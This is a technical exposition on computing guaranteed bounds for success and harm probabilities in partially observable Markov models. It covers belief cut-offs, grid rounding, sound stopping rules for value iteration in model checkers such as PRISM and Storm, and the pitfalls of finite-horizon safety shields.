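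For reaching a goal, the $r_n$ are lower bounds on $r$. Some upper bounds are easy to compute, such as the value for an agent that sees the state, but no general procedure can produce upper bounds that always converge to $r$. If one existed, a program could run it alongside the $r_n$ and stop once the two were close. This would approximate the value for every POMDP, which is impossible. The argument about refuges fails here because an agent may be able to put off a decision without reducing its chance of reaching the goal. Even after a million steps of listening, more listening may reveal something decisive or may be useless.

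A reach-avoid task is on the hard side of this divide because success requires reaching the goal. The question of whether any policy could cause harm with probability above some threshold is also on the hard side, because harm is then the goal to be reached. Bork and colleagues studied this second question in 2020, using examples such as an intruder who wants to enter a restricted area and sees only part of what happens.

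### What to put in place of an unexplored belief

A program can treat every belief as a state of a larger model in which nothing is hidden, the belief MDP. If $b_{a,z}$ is the belief after action $a$ and observation $z$, the value satisfies

$$V(b)=\max_a\sum_z \Pr(z\mid b,a)\,V(b_{a,z})$$

except at the goal, where it is 1, and at a crash, where it is 0. The program starts from the initial belief, follows the actions and observations outwards, and at some beliefs it stops. These are the belief cut-offs. It then inserts a number at each cut-off and solves the finite model that remains, which is a numerical problem with its own stopping rule.

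The right-hand side contains only a maximum and sums with nonnegative weights. Lowering a value at a cut-off can therefore never raise the result at the start, and raising it can never lower the result. If every inserted number is at most the true value, the result is a lower bound, and if every one is at least the true value, it is an upper bound. Which of the two is cautious depends on the claim:

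| Claim | Simplest number at a cut-off | Tighter number |
|---|---|---|
| Some policy succeeds with probability at least $p$ | 0 | Success probability of one fixed policy |
| No policy succeeds with probability above $q$ | 1 | Best success probability if the state were visible |
| No policy causes harm with probability above $\lambda$ | 1 | Highest probability of harm if the state were visible |

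In the second row, every cut-off counts as a success. This assumption is optimistic about outcomes, which makes it a conservative one for showing that better policies don't exist.

The number for the first row comes from Bork, Katoen and Quatmann (2022), in *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs*, and the numbers for the other two from the 2020 paper. Let $U^\sigma(s)$ be the success probability of a fixed policy $\sigma$ from state $s$, and $U^{\text{vis}}(s)$ the best success probability for an agent that sees the state. Then

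$$\sum_s b(s)\,U^{\sigma}(s)\;\le\;V(b)\;\le\;\sum_s b(s)\,U^{\text{vis}}(s)$$

The program calculates both functions once for each state, so each cut-off then requires only a weighted average. On the left, the agent follows the same policy whatever state it is in, while on the right it may follow a different policy in each state, which a real agent can't do without knowing which state it is in. Using the right-hand number to prove that a policy succeeds would therefore repeat the mistake of calling {L,R} safe because {L} and {R} are each safe.

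The program can stop exploring at any belief and at any time. Where and when it stops affects how far apart the bounds are, but both remain true. To achieve at least the success probability given by a lower bound, the agent has to follow the policy the computation found and switch to $\sigma$ at a cut-off.

### The two doors with a cut-off at a lead of three

In version 2, the belief depends only on how many more times the agent has heard one side than the other. Suppose the program explores every belief where this difference is at most two and cuts off at three.

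If it counts a cut-off as a crash, the agent's best option is to open the favoured door at a lead of two. It always gets that far eventually, so the lower bound is

$$\frac{1}{1+(3/17)^2}\approx 0.970$$

The fixed policy "open the door that the last answer named" gives a better value to use at the cut-offs. When one side first leads by three, the last answer named that side, so this policy succeeds with probability $1/(1+(3/17)^3)\approx0.9945$. Using this value at both cut-offs raises the lower bound at the start to 0.9945 as well. The agent can achieve this by listening until one side leads by three, which takes about four answers on average, and then opening that side's door.

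The quality of the bound depends on the quality of the guess $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ chooses between the doors by tossing a coin, each cut-off has a value of 0.5, the agent does better by stopping at a lead of two, and the bound stays at 0.970.

The upper bound assumes that the agent sees the state and so always opens the correct door. This gives every cut-off belief, and therefore the starting belief, a value of 1, whether the program explores leads of five or fifty. The bound is exact here because the true value is 1, and the lower bounds rise towards it as the program explores larger leads.

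The same calculation can give a very loose upper bound. Suppose the microphone only picks up a radio in the next room. Each answer names one of two stations, correctly 85% of the time, and has nothing to do with the doors, so the agent can't do better than 1/2. But its belief about the station keeps changing as it listens, so the program keeps finding new beliefs. Each cut-off gets a value of 1, because an agent that could see the state would succeed with certainty from there. In the finite model, the agent listens until it reaches a cut-off and collects that value. The upper bound therefore stays at 1 at every depth, twice the true value.

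Unlike the verdicts on supports, all these numbers depend on the exact probabilities in the model.

### Rounding beliefs to a grid

Another way to keep the model finite is to round beliefs. William Lovejoy proposed this in 1991, and in 2017 Gethin Norman, David Parker and Xueyi Zou described a version they had built into the model checker PRISM. The program uses a resolution $\eta$ and keeps only beliefs whose probabilities are all multiples of $1/\eta$. Any other belief is a weighted average of nearby beliefs it keeps, and the program replaces it with a random choice among them, using the weights as probabilities.

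This amounts to giving the agent a free hint, since it now learns which of the neighbouring beliefs applies. Extra information never makes the best policy worse, so rounding gives an upper bound. In mathematical terms, $V$ is convex:

$$V(b)\le\sum_i w_i\,V(b_i)\qquad\text{whenever}\quad b=\sum_i w_i\,b_i$$

Suppose the agent can't listen and assigns probability $x$ to state L. It opens the likelier door, so $V(x)=\max(x,1-x)$, which is 1/2 at even odds. With a resolution of 1, the grid contains only certainty about L and certainty about R, so rounding even odds gives a bound of 1. A resolution of 2 includes even odds and gives exactly 1/2. A resolution of 3 replaces even odds with 1/3 and 2/3, which gives 2/3. A higher resolution can therefore make the bound worse, unless the finer grid contains all the points of the coarser one. Over an unlimited number of steps, small hints can also add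 up, and refining the grid indefinitely is not guaranteed to bring the bound down to the true value.

Grids grow quickly as well. For $n$ lookalike states, the number of grid beliefs is

$$\binom{n+\eta-1}{\eta}$$

For Grid-av, a test problem with 17 states, PRISM produced 2,382 grid points at a resolution of 4. This is consistent with 14 of the states sharing an observation, which would give 2,380 points. At a resolution of 12, the formula for grid size gives 5.2 million points for those 14 states.

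In 2020, Bork and colleagues combined rounding with cut-offs in the model checker Storm. Their program builds only the grid beliefs it reaches while exploring, then repeatedly refines the model. In each round it can explore beliefs that it cut off before, raise the resolution for some observations, or recompute the neighbours of a belief on the finer grid. It uses rules of thumb to prioritise beliefs where the gap between the bounds is still wide and that nearly optimal policies are likely to reach. A bad choice makes the bound looser but still valid.

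### Clipping a belief

Rounding can't give lower bounds, because convexity puts the true value below the average of its neighbours. Belief clipping, from the 2022 paper, is a substitute. The program removes some probability from a belief $b$ and rescales the rest so that it becomes a chosen belief $\tilde b$. If it removes $\Delta$ in total, then for success probabilities

$$V(b)\ge(1-\Delta)\,V(\tilde b)$$

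The agent can act as if its belief were $\tilde b$, and with probability $1-\Delta$ that is the right description. The bound gives it no credit for the rest. (For general rewards, the removed part gets the worst total reward that any policy could collect, even one that sees the state.)

At a lead of three for L, clipping the probability of 0.0055 on R leaves certainty about L, which has value 1. The lower bound is therefore 0.9945, the same as with the good cut-off policy. Clipping in the other direction, from the belief at a lead of four to the one at a lead of three, removes much more probability. The program has to make R relatively more likely, which it can do only by removing probability from L, so it would have to remove 82% of the total.

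To find the target on a grid that requires the least clipping, Bork and colleagues solve a small optimisation problem for each clipped belief, with one yes-or-no variable for each candidate target. Solving these problems takes up most of the extra time.

### How close the bounds came

The 2020 experiments had a limit of one hour and 32 GB of memory, and the 2022 experiments had two hours and 64 GB. In the table, the 2020 lower bounds come from up to a minute of plain exploration and the 2022 ones from cut-offs without clipping. In Drone, a drone has to arrive at a target without meeting a moving obstacle that it can see only at close range. In Refuel, a vehicle that can't observe its own position has to find its way to a target without running out of fuel. The numbers are best success probabilities:

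| Task | States | If the state were visible | Bounds in 2020 | Bounds in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 4-1 | 1,226 | 0.98 | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.79 to 0.94 |
| Drone 4-2 | 1,226 | 0.98 | 0.96 to 0.97 | 0.86 to 0.97 |
| Refuel, small | 208 | 0.98 | 0.67 (exact) | 0.67 to 0.69 |
| Refuel, medium | 470 | 0.99 | 0.45 to 0.58 | 0.45 to 0.51 |
| Refuel, large | 892 | 1.00 | 0.43 to 0.83 | not in the main results |

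The two papers used slightly different versions of these tasks, so the last two columns aren't strictly comparable.

The 2022 lower bounds in the table took less than a second each to compute. On the small Refuel task, PRISM took 4,625 seconds, but that time covers both its lower bound of 0.67 and its upper bound of 0.72. On the medium task, the 2022 bounds show that some policy succeeds at least 45% of the time and that every policy fails at least 49% of the time. The value for a visible state, 0.99, would not have revealed this failure rate. On the large task, the lower bound of 0.43 is just as trustworthy, but these results don't show whether a much better policy exists.

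Clipping was mostly not worth the extra computation time. On a network model with 200,000 states, cut-offs alone gave a lower bound of 769 on the expected reward in 290 seconds, and the upper bound was 819. Adding clipping gave the same lower bound but took 6,640 seconds. The clearest exception was a rock-collecting task with 6,553 states, where the aim is to minimize the expected cost. Cut-offs alone gave an upper bound of 38 on the minimum expected cost, and adding clipping reduced it to 20, which matched the lower bound.

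When a model has only finitely many reachable beliefs, exploring them all can work better than approximating. In Crypt, an adversary tries to guess a secret. One version has about 70,000 states but finitely many reachable beliefs. Storm explored all of these beliefs in 8.5 seconds and found that the adversary succeeds with probability 0.2. The refinement loop with rounding had lowered the upper bound only to 0.94 when it reached its half-hour limit. That bound is correct but would be useless for showing that the secret is well protected. In 2020, Bork and colleagues remarked that models with finitely many reachable beliefs come up quite often, so it is worth trying plain exploration first.

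### Models in which hidden information never gets lost

None of these methods guarantees that the two bounds will ever meet, and by the theorem of Madani and colleagues, no method can guarantee it for all POMDPs. But a guarantee is possible for some classes of models.

Fijalkow and colleagues call a POMDP posterior-deterministic if the current state, the action and the next observation together leave at most one possible next state. An agent that knows the current state will therefore also know every later state, and the support never grows. Version 2 belongs to this class, because listening doesn't move anything and opening a door leads to a result the agent recognises. So does a robot that sees its own position but doesn't know which of several floor plans is correct. A robot that can't see its position and whose moves sometimes fail doesn't belong, because from a known cell it may end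 up in either of two cells that look the same. That appears to exclude the Refuel tasks.

Their algorithm explores a tree of beliefs with lower and upper bounds, but it treats three situations specially.

In the first, the agent can stay among a set of supports for as long as it likes, and observations there have different probabilities in different states. By staying long enough, it can find out which group of states it is in with as much confidence as it wants. The algorithm therefore splits the belief into those groups and values each one separately, as if the agent knew which group it was in. In version 2, this splits even odds into L and R and gives a value of $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot1=1$, without the algorithm having to count any answers.

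In the second, the agent can stay but learns nothing by staying. It can then reach only finitely many beliefs before it leaves, so the algorithm lists every way out and takes the best one. The radio example needs both rules. The algorithm first splits the belief by station, because the agent can tell the stations apart by listening. Within each group, the agent learns nothing more by listening, and the only ways out are the two doors, each with a success probability of 1/2. The upper bound, which had been stuck at 1, falls to the true value.

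The third situation occurs in the silent R example, where listening in L gives "left" half the time and listening in R always gives silence. If the state is R, L becomes less likely with each silence but never impossible. The algorithm deletes any state whose probability falls below a threshold $\theta=\varepsilon/(2|Q|)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error and $|Q|$ is the number of states. With four states and an allowed error of 1%, $\theta$ is 0.00125, and the algorithm deletes L after ten silences. It then treats R as certain and gets a lower bound of 0.9995. Because supports never grow in this class, the algorithm can delete states only a limited number of times along any path, which limits the total error.

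Fijalkow and colleagues prove that the bounds always meet, but their algorithm may take triply exponential time. At $n=5$, $2^{2^{2^n}}$ already has 1.3 billion digits. They have no matching lower bound, so they don't know whether the problem is that hard, and they report no implementation.

### Models that sometimes reveal the state

In a revealing POMDP, whenever the world moves to a state, there is a positive probability that the agent learns exactly which state it is. Version 1 of the two doors is revealing, but version 2 isn't, because an answer there can always be wrong. The approximation results below rely on this condition, which is stricter than requiring that the agent be certain to learn the exact state again and again.

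*Revealing POMDPs* gives an algorithm that approximates the best probability of reaching a goal in exponential time. Revelations supply the upper bound that is missing in general. The proof finds an optimal policy with some number of steps $m$ and some probability $q>0$ such that, from any belief, the agent learns within $m$ steps, with probability at least $q$, that it is at the goal or in a state from which it can't get there. The chance that the matter is still open after $km$ steps is then at most $(1-q)^k$. It follows that

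$$r_{km}\;\le\;r\;\le\;r_{km}+(1-q)^k$$

In version 1, listening once and then opening the named door settles the task with probability 1/2, so after ten such attempts fewer than one run in a thousand remains unsettled. Within the fixed number of steps, the algorithm calculates values at only a finite set of beliefs, which works because nearby beliefs have nearly the same value and errors can accumulate only over those steps. In this class, if policies can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1, some policy succeeds with probability exactly 1, so the gap between "limit-sure" and "almost sure" that complicates version 2 doesn't arise.

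Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026) extend the approach to long-run averages in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs*. In this setting, the agent collects a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and the goal is a high average over unlimited time. They motivate the class of revealing POMDPs with sensors that report either the exact value or nothing. If a state consists of two such readings and each sensor independently drops out 30% of the time, the agent sees the whole state in 49% of steps. A sensor that is always slightly off wouldn't qualify, however small the error.

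They also prove that even a crude estimate of these averages requires exponential time. They start with the problem of deciding whether an agent can avoid harm with probability one in an arbitrary POMDP. They assign a reward of 1 for every step in a safe state and 0 after harm, and add a chance at every step that the agent learns the exact state and a chance that the world returns to its start. If the agent can stay safe in the original model, its average is 1. If it can't, the repeated restarts ensure that it eventually comes to harm, so its average is 0. Any estimate with an error below 1/2 would distinguish the two cases and so solve the original problem, which is EXPTIME-hard.

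Exponential time is a worst-case bound, so it gives little idea of how long a program would take on a particular model. Belly and colleagues published a proof-of-concept program for revealing POMDPs, but it checks whether an objective can be met almost surely (with probability 1) and doesn't estimate probabilities. For a model with a few hundred states, the practical option is still to run Storm with cut-offs and see how close together the bounds are.

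## When may a repeated calculation of a probability stop?

Cutting off exploration leaves a finite model whose states are the beliefs the program kept, and the program still has to solve that model. It usually does so by value iteration. Suppose we want the highest probability of reaching a target, which is the crash if we want to bound harm. The program gives the target the value 1 and every other state the value 0. It then repeats this update for every state except the target:

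$$x_{k+1}(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x_k(s')$$

After $k$ rounds, $x_k(s)$ is the highest probability of reaching the target from $s$ within $k$ steps. These values never fall, and they approach the true probability from below, usually without equalling it. The program therefore needs a stopping rule. It usually stops once no value changes by more than a small threshold, often $10^{-6}$.

### Why a small change proves nothing

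Take a machine with one undecided state. At each step it stays there with probability $1-p$, crashes with probability $p/2$ and reaches the goal with probability $p/2$. The crash risk is 1/2 by symmetry, and value iteration gives

$$x_k=\frac{1-(1-p)^k}{2}$$

With $p=10^{-7}$, the first round raises the value from 0 to $5\times10^{-8}$. That change is below the threshold, so the program stops and reports a crash risk of one in 20 million.

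The change is small because the machine is slow, not because the calculation is nearly finished. In this example, the remaining error is always $(1-p)/p$, or about ten million, times the last change. Getting within $10^{-6}$ of the true probability would require a stopping threshold of about $10^{-13}$. In a large model, nobody knows this factor in advance.

Some programs instead test the relative change, which is the change divided by the new value. On this machine, such a program stops after about 950,000 rounds and reports 0.045, which is still one-eleventh of the correct value.

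The rule does work when the future is discounted. With a discount factor $\gamma$ per step, the error is at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest change in the last round, so a factor of 0.99 limits it to 99 times that change. *The Revised Practitioner’s Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) explains that this bound does not apply in verification because late events count in full.

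The model checkers PRISM and Storm have made the same mistake. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) ran both on a small model whose true answer is 0.75. With a threshold of $10^{-6}$, both returned 0.7248. A threshold of $10^{-8}$ gave 0.7497, but the output didn't show how close either number was to the true answer.

Every $x_k$ is a lower bound on the true probability, so stopping early gives a cautious estimate of the chance of reaching the goal but understates the risk of a crash.

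### Iterating from both sides

In 2014, Serge Haddad and Benjamin Monmege proposed a fix called interval iteration. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that two groups discovered the underlying stopping rule independently. The program runs a second value iteration that starts from 1 instead of 0 in every undecided state. States that can't reach the target stay at 0. The second set of values never rises, and each state's true probability always lies between its two values. Once those values differ by less than $2\varepsilon$, their midpoint is within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability.

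For the slow machine, the upper value after $k$ rounds is $(1+(1-p)^k)/2$, so the gap between the upper and lower values is $(1-p)^k$. The program needs about 131 million rounds to get within $10^{-6}$. On Quatmann and Katoen's small model, PRISM and Storm both needed roughly 300,000 rounds, but this time they returned the right answer.

One could also calculate in advance a number of rounds that is always enough, but this number grows exponentially with the size of the model. Interval iteration can stop much sooner if its bounds converge quickly.

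To claim that the risk is below some limit, it is safer to compare the limit with the upper value than with the midpoint, which can be too low by up to $\varepsilon$.

### Loops in which the agent can stay forever

The upper values don't always come down. Suppose the agent faces the two doors at even odds and the microphone is dead. Listening leaves its belief unchanged, and opening a door succeeds with probability 1/2. The best success probability satisfies

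$$V=\max\left(V,\tfrac12\right)$$

The true value is 1/2, but every number from 1/2 to 1 solves this equation. The lower value reaches 1/2 in the first round, while the upper value stays at 1 forever, because the value of listening always equals the state's current value.

An end component is a set of states in which the agent can choose to remain forever, visiting all of them again and again. The slow machine's undecided state isn't one, because the agent can't stop the machine from eventually leaving it.

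The remedy is to find these loops with a graph search and collapse each into a single state, keeping only the actions that can lead out. In the example, this removes listening and leaves $V=1/2$. A collapsed loop with no way out gets the value 0, unless it is the target. Every policy then eventually reaches either the target or a state with value 0. The gap between the bounds is at most the highest probability that a run has reached neither after $k$ steps, which now goes to zero as $k$ grows.

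Collapsing wouldn't have helped with the radio in the next room, where the upper bound of 1 came from the values at the cut-offs.

Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, force a stop differently. Their models give a range for each transition probability, and the calculation assumes the worst case within these ranges. In one of their examples, the lower value settles at 0.1 while the upper value stays at 1. They therefore multiply the upper values by a factor $\alpha$ slightly below 1 in every round, which pushes them down until they meet the lower ones. The program then returns the lower value. They prove that this value never exceeds the true one, and that $\alpha$ can be chosen to achieve any desired relative error.

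However, after this shrinking, the upper value is no longer an upper bound. For the slow machine, with the goal as the target and $\alpha=0.999$, the two values meet after about 8,000 rounds, and the program reports a success probability of 0.0004 instead of 0.5. An $\alpha$ much closer to 1 would fix this, but choosing it requires knowing how slow the model is, which is what was missing before. The result is still a valid lower bound on success, but the same method could not show that a risk is small, because that requires an upper bound.

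### Two faster ways to an upper bound

Quatmann and Katoen's sound value iteration calculates an upper bound from the progress made so far. In a model without choices, let $x_k(s)$ be the probability of reaching the target from $s$ within $k$ steps, and $y_k(s)$ the probability that the run is still undecided after $k$ steps. Let $v$ be the highest true value among the undecided states, and $s$ a state that has it. A run from $s$ either reaches the target within $k$ steps or is still undecided, and in that case its chance is at most $v$ from then on. So

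$$v\le x_k(s)+y_k(s)\,v,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad v\le\frac{x_k(s)}{1-y_k(s)}$$

The state with the highest value is unknown, so the program uses the largest of these fractions over all undecided states as an upper bound and the smallest as a lower bound. On the slow machine, one round is enough, because $x_1=p/2$ and $y_1=1-p$ make both bounds 1/2. In Quatmann and Katoen's example without choices, the fractions for the three undecided states after three rounds are 0.3/0.4, 0.003/0.004 and 0.00003/0.00004. All three equal 0.75, so the program has found the true value.

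When the agent has choices, the best policy for the first $k$ steps may not be the best one later. In another of their examples, the true value is 0.5, but the fractions for the policy preferred in the second round would put the upper bound at 0.29. The program avoids this by calculating how far the bound can fall before a different action would look better, and never lowers it further. In the second round of this example, it stops at 0.75.

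The method still requires loops to be collapsed. On 130 test cases, it was about 20% faster on average than interval iteration, and a version that solves the model piece by piece was competitive with the unsound rule.

Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, start from the observation that the unsound rule usually gives a good answer and only lacks a proof. Their program works as follows:

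1. Run ordinary value iteration until the changes are small.
2. Guess an upper bound by adding a small margin to every value.
3. Apply the update to the guess. If no value rises, the guess is a true upper bound.
4. If the guess fails, go back to step 1 with a smaller threshold.

The test in step 3 works because the update preserves order. Values that start from 0 begin below the guess. If the update doesn't raise the guess, no number of further rounds can lift them above it. (Another program can repeat this check with a single update, so an accepted guess can serve as a certificate, the subject of *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025).)

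In Hartmanns and Kaminski's example, the true value is 0.5 and the allowed error is 0.05. Ordinary value iteration stops after four rounds at 0.42. The program then tests 0.47 as an upper bound and rejects it because the next update raises it to 0.476. After nine rounds, the program tests 0.524, which the update lowers to 0.519. The true value must then lie between 0.479 and 0.519.

On the slow machine, the program rejects every guess below 1/2. It still needs at least 131 million rounds, but it doesn't report a risk of one in 20 million.

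An accepted guess for a probability is correct even if the loops haven't been collapsed, but the program may then keep guessing forever. Hartmanns and colleagues found several models on which it finished only when the loops were collapsed. However, it stopped on all 94 of Hartmanns and Kaminski's test cases, usually taking less than 50% longer than the unsound rule. In many of the cases with a large delay, the unsound rule had given a wrong answer.

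### How often were the tools wrong?

Hartmanns and colleagues ran these methods on 80 benchmarks in Storm and in mcsta, another model checker. They set the threshold or allowed error to $10^{-6}$ and counted an answer as wrong only if its relative error exceeded $10^{-3}$:

| Method | Wrong answers in Storm | Wrong answers in mcsta |
|---|---|---|
| Plain value iteration | 5 | 7 |
| Optimistic value iteration | 0 | 2 |
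| Sound value iteration | 0 | 13 |
| Interval iteration | 0 | 12 |

Of the 80 benchmarks, 71 had reference answers, and plain value iteration was wrong on 7% of those 71 in Storm and 10% in mcsta. Hartmanns and colleagues deliberately included difficult models, so these percentages aren't error rates for everyday use. But the errors were at least a thousand times larger than one might expect from the threshold.

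In the mcsta column, two methods with a proof of correctness gave more wrong answers than the one without. Hartmanns and colleagues blame this at least partly on bugs in the code that collapses loops, which a proof about the algorithm doesn't cover.

Guaranteeing sound results added little runtime in Storm. Plain value iteration was the fastest method, but it solved only 74 benchmarks correctly, while two sound methods, optimistic value iteration and interval iteration, each solved 77.

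Users may still get the unsound stopping rule unless they select another. Quatmann and Katoen wrote in 2018 that PRISM and Storm both used plain value iteration by default, and Hartmanns and Kaminski wrote in 2019 that several model checkers still did. According to Hartmanns and colleagues, every tool that took part in QComp, a competition for such programs, uses some variant of value iteration by default. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, a 2026 tutorial by Volk, Heck and colleagues, gives Storm's default precision as $10^{-6}$ and shows how to select optimistic value iteration. The precision setting limits the error under a sound method, but under plain value iteration it limits only the change in the last step. Anyone who wants to rely on a reported probability should therefore select a sound method explicitly and name it.

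### Rounding errors

All of these arguments assume exact arithmetic, but most programs use floating-point numbers with about 16 significant digits. If the slow machine had $p=10^{-17}$, the computer would round $1-p$ to exactly 1, and the upper value would never decrease. That error is harmless because the bound is still true. Rounding an upper value down is more dangerous, because after many iterations the value could end up below the true probability.

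Directed rounding keeps rounding errors from pushing the true probability outside the computed interval. The program rounds every operation on the upper values up and every operation on the lower values down, so rounding can only widen the interval. It must also round the model's own numbers this way, since even 0.1 has no exact binary form. In 2022, Arnd Hartmanns described how to build this into a model checker.

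Exact arithmetic with fractions avoids rounding, but the fractions can become very long. One such method, rational search, takes the result of value iteration, looks for a nearby simple fraction and checks whether it solves the equations exactly. In experiments on 80 benchmarks, it was never wrong but solved only 25 within the 15-minute limit.

Methods that are exact in theory can also return wrong probabilities. Linear programming treats the update equations as constraints and solves them all at once. Policy iteration evaluates one policy exactly, improves it and repeats. Hartmanns and colleagues tested both on models with two chains of states, where each step forward has a 50% chance of sending the agent back to the start. The agent can also jump straight to an end, with equal chances of winning and losing. The best winning probability is 2/3, but the jump looks better until the values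 for the slow route have grown enough. For long enough chains, policy iteration and all nine floating-point linear programming solvers returned about 1/2. The commercial solver Gurobi failed beyond a length of 18 with its default tolerance, and beyond 28 with its strictest. Storm's exact arithmetic gave the right answer but took longer.

Rounding can also keep a program from stopping. Bahmani and colleagues' second algorithm repeatedly improves the worst-case choice of probabilities. In exact arithmetic, it could stop when the values no longer change. But in floating-point arithmetic, a value can alternate forever between 2 and 1.999…, so their program stops as soon as the total no longer falls.

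Precise arithmetic also helps little if the model's probabilities are rough estimates. Volk and colleagues calculate a winning probability of 0.63 for a children's board game with a fair die. If each face can instead have any probability from 5/36 to 7/36, the best winning probability lies anywhere from 0.43 to 0.80.

### Stopping before the bounds meet

If a time limit interrupts interval iteration, the two values still enclose the true probability. For the slow machine with $p=10^{-7}$, they are:

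| Rounds | Lower value | Upper value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00000005 | 0.99999995 |
| 1 million | 0.048 | 0.952 |
| 10 million | 0.316 | 0.684 |
| 132 million | 0.499999 | 0.500001 |

After a million rounds, the interval is correct but too wide to be of much use. How narrow it must be depends on the question. The program needs only about 2.2 million rounds to prove that the crash risk is above 10%, and about 16 million to prove that it is below 60%. It can stop as soon as the relevant end of the interval crosses the limit, even if the interval is still wide.

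Not all of the faster methods give an interval if interrupted. Sound value iteration does, once every undecided state has some chance of being decided within the rounds completed so far. Optimistic value iteration has only a lower bound until it accepts a guessed upper bound, so interrupting it before then gives no more information about the highest possible risk than the unsound rule would.

In a POMDP, the program may stop early twice, first while exploring beliefs and then while iterating on the resulting finite model. The result is a guaranteed bound only if both errors are in the same direction. For an upper bound, the program must use overestimates at the cut-offs and compute a proven upper bound on the finite model. If it runs plain value iteration on that model instead, the result may be above or below the true probability, even if every cut-off value was an overestimate.

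## Does a guarantee for a limited number of steps protect the agent afterwards?

Some limits on planning are deliberate. A planner may look only a fixed number of steps ahead or give later events less weight, and many planners must choose an action before the agent's next move is due. The agent's safety after the last step the planner considered depends on the state the agent has reached by then.

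### Tasks that end within the horizon

A fixed horizon doesn't weaken a safety guarantee if the task ends within it. Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki (2018), in *Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives*, plan for a robot that has to fetch a cup from a kitchen without hitting chairs whose positions it knows only roughly. They search for policies that finish within $h$ steps, and argue that longer ones are useless to a robot with a limited battery. An SMT solver finds a path to the goal for one sequence of observations, and the program then tries to extend it to cover all the others. If that fails, the program rules the path out and the solver looks for another. When no paths are left, the program raises $h$. The horizon can make this search miss a valid policy, but it can't make the search accept an invalid one.

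However, safety limits differ in what they apply to. Wang and colleagues limit the probability of an unsafe state in each belief along the way, and *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) uses a similar limit. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) distinguishes limits at each moment from a limit on the whole mission. For example, an agent can meet a 1% limit on the chance of danger at each of 100 moments and still be certain to be in danger at one of them, chosen at random. The difference disappears if harm is permanent, because an agent that crashed at step 50 is still in the crash state at step 100.

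### A trap one step past the horizon

If the agent has to avoid harm indefinitely, there is no such natural end. A shield might look three steps ahead before every move and allow any action that lets the agent avoid a crash for those three steps. In the example with the archway and the one-way passage, the shield allows the agent to go through the archway to P1 because the crash comes only on step 4. At P1 it looks ahead again, finds the crash three steps ahead and blocks the only available action. Both checks were correct, but the second came too late. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has a picture of the same problem, in which a robot that looks two cells ahead can avoid one vat of acid but steps onto a conveyor belt that ends in another.

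Looking four steps ahead would be enough here, but it would not be enough if the passage had four cells. Some number of steps is always enough, but in the ten-loop model that number is about 6.5 billion.

A better repair is to require the agent to end up somewhere safe. Let $T$ be a deadlock-free set of supports without crash states, so the agent can always stay in $T$. The shield allows an action only if some policy can then avoid harm for the rest of the $k$ steps and is certain to end in $T$.

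If this check succeeds once, it also succeeds at the next step, because the agent can follow the rest of the same policy, which brings it into $T$ after $k-1$ steps, and then take one more action that stays in $T$. Control theorists call this property recursive feasibility. In the example, $T$ can contain the goal and the three supports in which the agent can keep listening. No policy leads from P1 to any of these without risking a crash, so the shield blocks the archway however short its horizon. A short horizon now only makes the shield more restrictive, whereas without $T$ it made the shield too permissive.

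Runs of limited length can still help to find such a set. In *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use them to guess what the agent should remember. In their example, a robot moves towards a wall with two doors, at heights 0 to 1 and 2 to 3. It gets a single reading of its height, which is exactly one unit too high or too low, but it doesn't know which. The program proposes remembering $w$, the reading adjusted for the robot's movements since. If $w$ is between 1 and 2 at the wall, the true height is $w-1$ or $w+1$, and both are inside a door.

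So far this is only a guess based on short runs. The program then looks for a set of memory values from which the robot can stay safe indefinitely, and the guarantee depends only on that set. A bad guess can keep the program from finding a proof, but any proof it does find is still valid. For example, if the program recorded only that the height is within one unit of $w$, it would have to allow for heights between the doors. The tool settled 29 of 30 problems with continuous states and actions, either by finding a strategy or by proving that none exists, in a median time of 15.6 seconds.

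### How small risks add up

The same condition matters when each stretch of time carries a small risk. Suppose the agent notices harm when it happens, and let $C$ be a set of beliefs with two properties. From every belief in $C$, the agent's policy avoids harm for the next 100 steps with probability at least 0.999, and if it does avoid harm, its belief at the end is again in $C$. The chance of surviving each block, given that the agent survived the earlier ones, is then at least 0.999. Multiplying these gives a bound for 10,000 steps:

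$$0.999^{100}\approx 0.905$$

Without the second property, no such bound follows. For example, an agent that enters a one-way passage of 100 cells is certain to crash at the start of the second block, even though it was perfectly safe during the first.

If the agent may also leave $C$ with probability up to $\eta$ in each block, one can count leaving as harm. With $\eta=0.001$, the bound for 10,000 steps falls to $0.998^{100}$, or about 0.82. Even with $\eta=0$, the bound for a million steps is only 0.00005. The guarantee is worthless by then, although harm may still be unlikely. For a useful guarantee over unlimited operation, the risk per block has to shrink fast enough to keep the total risk small. If it starts at 0.001 and halves with each block, the total stays below 0.002.

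Some shields renew the allowed risk at every step, which is much weaker. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual rule, for models in which the agent sees the state. The shield allows action $a$ in state $s$ if

$$P_{\max}^{h}(s,a)\ge 1-\theta$$

where the left side is the best probability of staying safe for $h$ steps when $a$ comes first. "Best" assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, but the agent is free to take another risk. Suppose one action crashes with probability 1% and otherwise changes nothing, while waiting is safe. With $\theta=0.01$, the shield allows the risky action every time, and an agent that takes it 100 times in a row survives with probability 0.37. The paper acknowledges that the agent may reach a state where the guarantee no longer holds.

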